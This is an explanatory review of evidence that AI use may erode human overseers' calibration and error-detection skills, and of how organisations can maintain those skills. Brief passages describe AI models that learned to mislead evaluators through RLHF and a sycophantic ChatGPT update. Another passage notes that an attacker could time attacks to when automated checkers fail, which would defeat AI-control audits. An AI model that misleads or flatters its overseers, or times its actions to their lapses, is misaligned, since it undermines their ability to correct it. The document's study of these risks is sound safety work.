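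In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone. Part of this gap came from a design flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the first 12 problems right, and the AI helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. The second experiment screened people before the AI appeared, and the gap was smaller, with scores of 71 and 77 percent. People who had used the AI also skipped more problems, but this difference was significant only in the first experiment.

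The experiments show that using AI briefly can lower performance immediately afterwards, but they can't establish whether the cause is less practice or lower motivation. Adults don't forget how to do fractions after 15 minutes with a chatbot. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems by hand, so they had more recent practice. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people who had just lost access to a chatbot that gave them answers without effort had little reason to try hard.

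Liu and colleagues also found that the damage was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for direct answers, who solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints or explanations. But people in the AI group who said they had never used the AI solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the comparison group. Since both had worked without help, this difference suggests that the more able or motivated participants chose to use the AI less.

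The most relevant result on base rates is still from the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, in which people's own first diagnoses drifted towards the disease that a skewed AI kept predicting. Those participants seem to have learned a wrong base rate rather than lost the ability to use a correct one. A hospital could correct a wrong base rate by showing its staff accurate figures, but restoring a lost ability would require training.

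### Calibration and inflated self-estimates

Short experiments show that AI use can improve or worsen people's calibration, apparently depending on how confident the AI seems. In the income-prediction study by Li, Yang and colleagues, most people's calibration worsened as their confidence moved closer to the AI's. In the blood-cell experiment, a cautious AI improved people's calibration.

People who learn with AI don't always overrate what they have learned. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI reported learning more, and they had, so the AI group had at least a rough sense that they were missing something. But the ratings were on a seven-point scale, which can't be compared directly with a quiz score, so some people in that group may still have thought they knew more than they did.

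Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) provide weak evidence on longer-term AI use in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share of participants using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent. On the most complex of four maths problems, 48 percent of answers were correct, but participants' belief that their answers were correct was about 35 percentage points higher.

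The study doesn't show that AI use made anyone overconfident, because it had no comparison group and people tend to be overconfident about hard problems with or without AI. Some participants also dropped out between surveys while new ones joined. The question about belief went only to people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, so the two percentages may not describe the same people. A better study would give the same calibration test to AI users and non-users at the start and again after six months.

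None of the experiments and surveys described here did that for either calibration or statistical reasoning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this kind of evidence is hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover far more people but don't show what they can do without AI.

AI researchers also appear to have rarely studied how long-term AI use affects users. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, such as "skill formation", and much of the relevant work appears in medical and psychology journals.

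### Population trends and earlier technologies

Population surveys can't show whether these abilities decline with AI use. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests the numeracy of people aged 16 to 65 in about 30 countries. Between its first round, in the 2010s, and its second, in 2022 and 2023, average numeracy rose in some countries and fell in others. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while testing for the second round was under way, so these changes provide little evidence about the effects of chatbots. The survey also tests different people in each round, so ageing, migration and changes in schooling can all change a country's average.

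Some similar fears about earlier technologies proved wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. They also cite an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Part of that link may exist because people in cognitive decline stop using phones and computers. A well-known finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up has repeatedly failed to replicate.

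The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring. Margondai and colleagues describe research in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, and it then declined faster over three years. So whether a tool harms a skill seems to depend on which part of the task it takes over and how much people still practice the skill.

A pupil with a calculator still has to decide which calculation to do, while a chatbot can choose the method, do the calculation and write up the answer. Margondai and colleagues think this might make generative AI more harmful than earlier tools, but they call the idea a hypothesis with early and limited support. Calculators also make almost no mistakes, so the classroom studies can't show whether people who rely on a tool can still catch its errors.

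## How a decline would weaken oversight, and what maintains ability

The evidence that AI use erodes these abilities is patchy, but an organisation that relies on human overseers still needs to know how a decline would weaken oversight. The effect depends on which ability declines.

### What each loss would do

A radiologist with poor calibration can use their checking time on the wrong cases. Suppose they have time to reread 100 of 200 scans and pick the ones they feel least sure about. They feel 95 percent sure about each of the 100 scans of new patients but are right about only 80. They feel 85 percent sure about each of the 100 follow-up scans and are right about 95. So they reread the follow-up scans, which contain 5 of their mistakes, and don't reread the new patients' scans, which contain 20.

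The income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues supports part of this. When people made the final decision with AI advice, those with worse calibration were less accurate (a correlation of −0.22) and more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right (0.34). But they less often switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (−0.23). Most participants were overconfident, and people who rarely change their minds are less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

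An overseer who makes a base-rate error, forgetting how rare faults are, may treat each flag as near proof of a fault and reject many sound outputs. After finding that most flags were false, they might start to ignore all flags, including the correct ones.

When people combine their own judgment with an AI's poorly, they lose some of the benefit of what they know. In the chest X-ray experiment, professionals had useful information that the AI lacked, but on average they gained nothing from seeing its predictions. *EduPanel* (2026) found something similar when experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 percent of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of correct outputs, yet they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17 percent) as when it was wrong (21 percent). It makes sense for experts to keep their own rating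 after spotting an AI error, but the low revision rate for correct outputs suggests that they may have missed chances to improve.

| Declining ability | Likely failure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Checks go to the wrong cases, and people ignore good advice | Experiments tested the link with reliance; among radiologists there is only a correlation; the effect on which cases people check is inferred |
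| Use of base rates | People misread flags | Word problems show the misreading; its effect on how many AI errors people catch is inferred |
| Combining evidence | People waste what they know or count it twice | An experiment with 227 radiologists tested this |

These studies compared people with different levels of ability, or trained some participants, but none followed people as they lost an ability. It is reasonable to infer that someone who gets worse at calibration will also get worse at oversight, though no one has observed this.

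### Why better checking can leave weaker people

An organisation might also deliberately let its overseers' skill decline, because maintaining it costs more than it seems to be worth. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for the same errors. The checker sometimes fails, and everyone knows when it has.

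The model measures detection by the sensitivity index, d'. If the sources of evidence are independent, their squared d' values add up:

d'² = untrained people's evidence + trained skill + checker's evidence

Untrained people contribute 0.25. The checker contributes 2.25, 6.25 or 16, depending on how good it is, and nothing when it fails. Skill fades by 15 percent per period unless the organisation pays for training or has people do some of the routine work by hand. The organisation chooses whatever minimises the total cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

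The value of skill depends on what the checker already catches. Suppose trained skill contributes 0.48 and the organisation considers adding 1 more unit. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the extra unit raises detection by about 10 percentage points alongside the weakest checker, but by only 0.2 points alongside the strongest. The organisation with the strongest checker therefore buys less skill. Gan and Gan calculate the following detection rates after a long period without failures:

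| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would catch 12.6 percent of errors, so the organisation with the strongest checker has kept little more ability than that. The organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, so most of the gap closes within ten periods.

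These results come from a model with invented parameters, not from measurements in a real organisation. The modelled organisation bears the full harm of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill, so the results don't show that it made a mistake. Over many periods, including failures, it misses 8.8 percent of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0 percent with the weakest. During failures alone, it misses 41.3 percent with the strongest and 23.0 percent with the weakest. Keeping less skill is still the better choice for the organisation because failures take up only a fifth of the time.

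An organisation may still want a guaranteed minimum detection rate, because a good average doesn't excuse a hospital for missing most bleeds in a particular week. In the model, requiring people to always be able to catch at least half of errors without the checker raises costs by about 15 percent with the strongest checker and doesn't raise them with the other two. An organisation that bears only 30 percent of the harm from missed errors keeps much less skill. With the middle checker, its detection rate at the start of a failure is 23 percent instead of 50 percent.

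The model makes assumptions that favour its conclusion. It treats the evidence from people and the checker as independent, but the radiologists and the AI in the X-ray experiment had much of the same information. Some tools may also make expertise more valuable, for instance by giving a specialist something to interpret. Gan and Gan acknowledge this possibility. Their model also leaves out automation bias, which would reduce detection while the checker is working.

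### Accepting more false alarms

When the checker fails, an organisation can catch more errors immediately by flagging outputs on weaker evidence. With the strongest checker gone, people catch 21.5 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Their d' is:

z(0.215) − z(0.05) = −0.789 − (−1.645) = 0.856

If they accept a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, d' stays the same because their skill hasn't changed. The hit rate's position on the bell curve is now:

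z(hit rate) = 0.856 + z(0.20) = 0.856 − 0.842 = 0.014

This corresponds to a detection rate of 50.6 percent, more than double the previous rate. But for every 1,000 sound outputs, people now flag 200 instead of 50. The organisation needs somewhere to send the extra 150 flagged outputs, or enough time to let them wait. It could also suspend the service until the checker is back, which amounts to flagging every output.

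### Why retraining comes too late

A plan to retrain people once the checker has failed leaves a gap. Gan and Gan give an example in which overseers need 1 unit of skill to meet the organisation's target, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the failure. If they start with exactly 1 unit, they meet the target at first but then fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To stay at 1 or above until the training takes effect, they must start with:

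1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

If a share q of skill survives each period and new training takes L periods to take effect, the starting skill must be at least the required level divided by q^(L−1). A hospital could start with less skill if trainees were already due to qualify before new training took effect, or if its radiologists kept up their skills by checking scans by hand.

The reserve matters more if someone can choose when errors appear. Researchers on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm, have proposed that people audit the outputs a trusted model rates most suspicious. Gan and Gan point out that such plans assume an audit always exposes an attack. In their model, people would miss 78.5 percent of errors if an attacker waited for the strongest checker to fail, compared with a long-run average of 8.8 percent. Catching 99 percent of attempts during a failure,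 with 5 percent false alarms, would take 6.3 times the skill that the organisation with the middle checker keeps.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that overseeing AI agents itself weakens the abilities oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets for handling its rare failures. People who oversee an agent no longer gather evidence or work through the problem themselves, so they practice those skills less. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, yet have to step in at short notice.

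Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop in AI training that developers could set off without intending to. Developers often train models on human feedback, and they may treat a user's approval of an agent's plan as a sign of success. But a tired or deskilled overseer approves plans that merely read well. If those approvals enter training, the next model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would encourage even less scrutiny.

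The first step, that oversight wears down ability, has the weakest support. The paper relies partly on self-reports and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether doctors became worse at working without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They note that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people lose abilities by overseeing them.

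The later steps have better evidence, because user approval has already entered training with bad results. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company thinks this and other changes may together have made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. This could have happened without any decline in users' abilities, since people at any skill level can enjoy flattery.

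Training on fallible judgements can also make errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people would rate highly. After this training, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of answers on a question-answering task, up from 42.9 percent, and 45.7 percent of programs, up from 31.3 percent. Models trained on a more accurate signal misled people far less often. The experiment used older models, and the training changed their output, not the evaluators' ability.

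Weak checking could let errors into training data more directly when people correct labels that an AI has produced. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators who viewed AI more favourably left more of its errors uncorrected, and that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Developers might not notice the resulting errors. They commonly test a reward model, which predicts human ratings, on ratings they held back from training. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), this test can't reveal an error that all the raters share if the same people supplied both sets of ratings.

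Human approval can therefore train a model badly, and training can produce a model that misleads people. But nobody has shown the full loop, in which overseers get worse, their judgements change a model, and that model weakens their abilities further. Developers could interrupt such a loop without knowing how common it is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest auditing approvals against independent measures of oversight quality, such as whether the approver catches planted errors.

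### How much checking machines can take over

If machines can do the checking, a decline in human skill may not matter much. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people recruited online and 80.6 percent for majority votes among them.

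A majority vote of people was right on 71.3 percent of the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Showing them search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict or reasoning, raised it to 91.3 percent. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that gave close to the best results on these same sentences, so the gain from dividing the work may be slightly smaller elsewhere.

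Machines could therefore take over about 85 percent of this checking. On the 280 hard sentences that remained, people without assistance got about 30 more right than the AI did. This advantage was fragile because it would disappear if people's accuracy on those sentences fell by 11 percentage points. A better AI fact-checker could also eliminate it.

The kind of help that worked best also changed as people gained experience. Jain and colleagues found that once raters had practised, even the search results no longer helped, and displays that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. An organisation that hands over most of its checking would have to keep testing whether its people still do better on the hard cases.

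Replacing human raters with AI judges would weaken the feedback loop in one respect, because tired people would no longer supply the ratings. But AI judges trained on skewed human ratings could pass the skew on to later models, and according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the source of the skew would then be harder to trace.

### What maintains ability

The most direct remedy is to have people regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that organisations should require such practice instead of relying on individuals' good intentions.

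Aviation provides some evidence that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan describe a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. If the same holds for radiologists, twenty years' experience won't make up for two years of reading scans only with assistance. But the study was observational, so pilots who practised more may have differed in other ways, and it measured flying rather than error detection.

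Simulation can replace some real work, which is useful when failures are rare. A 2011 meta-analysis that Gan and Gan cite found that medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But exercises may not reproduce the variety of routine cases, so a radiologist who practises on fifty clear bleeds may still miss an unusual one.

Some regulators require recent practice. Under US rules, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Each year, operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. The EU's AI Act requires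 overseers to be competent, but has no comparable rule for keeping them competent.

Encouraging people to practice may achieve little on its own. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Counting practice is not enough either, because someone can complete seven shifts without meeting a difficult fault. Gan and Gan acknowledge that none of the evidence they review isolates the effect of a change in practice on a person's later ability to detect errors unaided.

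The abilities needed to handle uncertainty may require different exercises from those that maintain technical skill. For example, a radiologist who reads scans without AI gets no practice at interpreting its flags. The Bayesian training studies support teaching that skill with natural frequencies. To practise calibration, overseers could record their confidence while working unaided and then see the answers, though such feedback doesn't always work.

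### Detecting a decline early

To detect a decline, an organisation needs a baseline from before it introduces the AI. It can repeat a seeded-error test with and without the AI every few months, using new cases of similar difficulty. Comparing the two scores helps separate lost skill from inattention, though low motivation can look like lost skill. Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the checker alone on the same cases, because its performance can deteriorate without visible failure.

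Their formula also predicts that if people working alone have a d'² of 2.71 and the checker has 6.25, together they should reach 8.96. A lower result means that the people's evidence overlaps with the checker's or that people aren't making full use of the checker.

Small tests will miss small declines. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d' with a standard error of about 0.25 for someone who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound cases. Two such tests would reliably show one person's decline only if their detection rate fell from 50 percent to about 24 percent. Averaging the changes for 20 overseers would reveal a fall from 50 to about 44 percent, if they all declined by similar amounts. Increasing the number of sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

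Test results aren't directly comparable with performance at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists flagged 34 percent of a set of examinations during normal screening, while radiologists in a study with many more cancers than usual flagged 59 percent of the same examinations without AI. The study radiologists found 84 percent of the cancers, compared with 64 percent in normal screening, but also flagged 33 percent of the cancer-free examinations, compared with 4 percent. These figures imply a d' of about 1.4 in the study and 2.0 in normal screening, so a lower threshold for flagging doesn't fully explain the difference. Different people and working conditions may explain some of it. It is safer to compare each overseer's results with their own earlier results on the same kind of test.

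Errors planted in ordinary work can reveal a decline between tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss them could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either sign could mean that reviewers have become more efficient, so it is a reason to test them but not proof of a decline. This monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and staff who know that review time counts can inflate it by leaving the window open.

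Gan and Gan propose a design that a hospital group could use to find out whether the AI is causing a decline: introduce it to departments in random order and test unaided performance throughout. Departments still waiting for the AI would show how scores change without it. The group could also randomly assign some departments extra practice to test whether practice prevents a decline and how much is enough.
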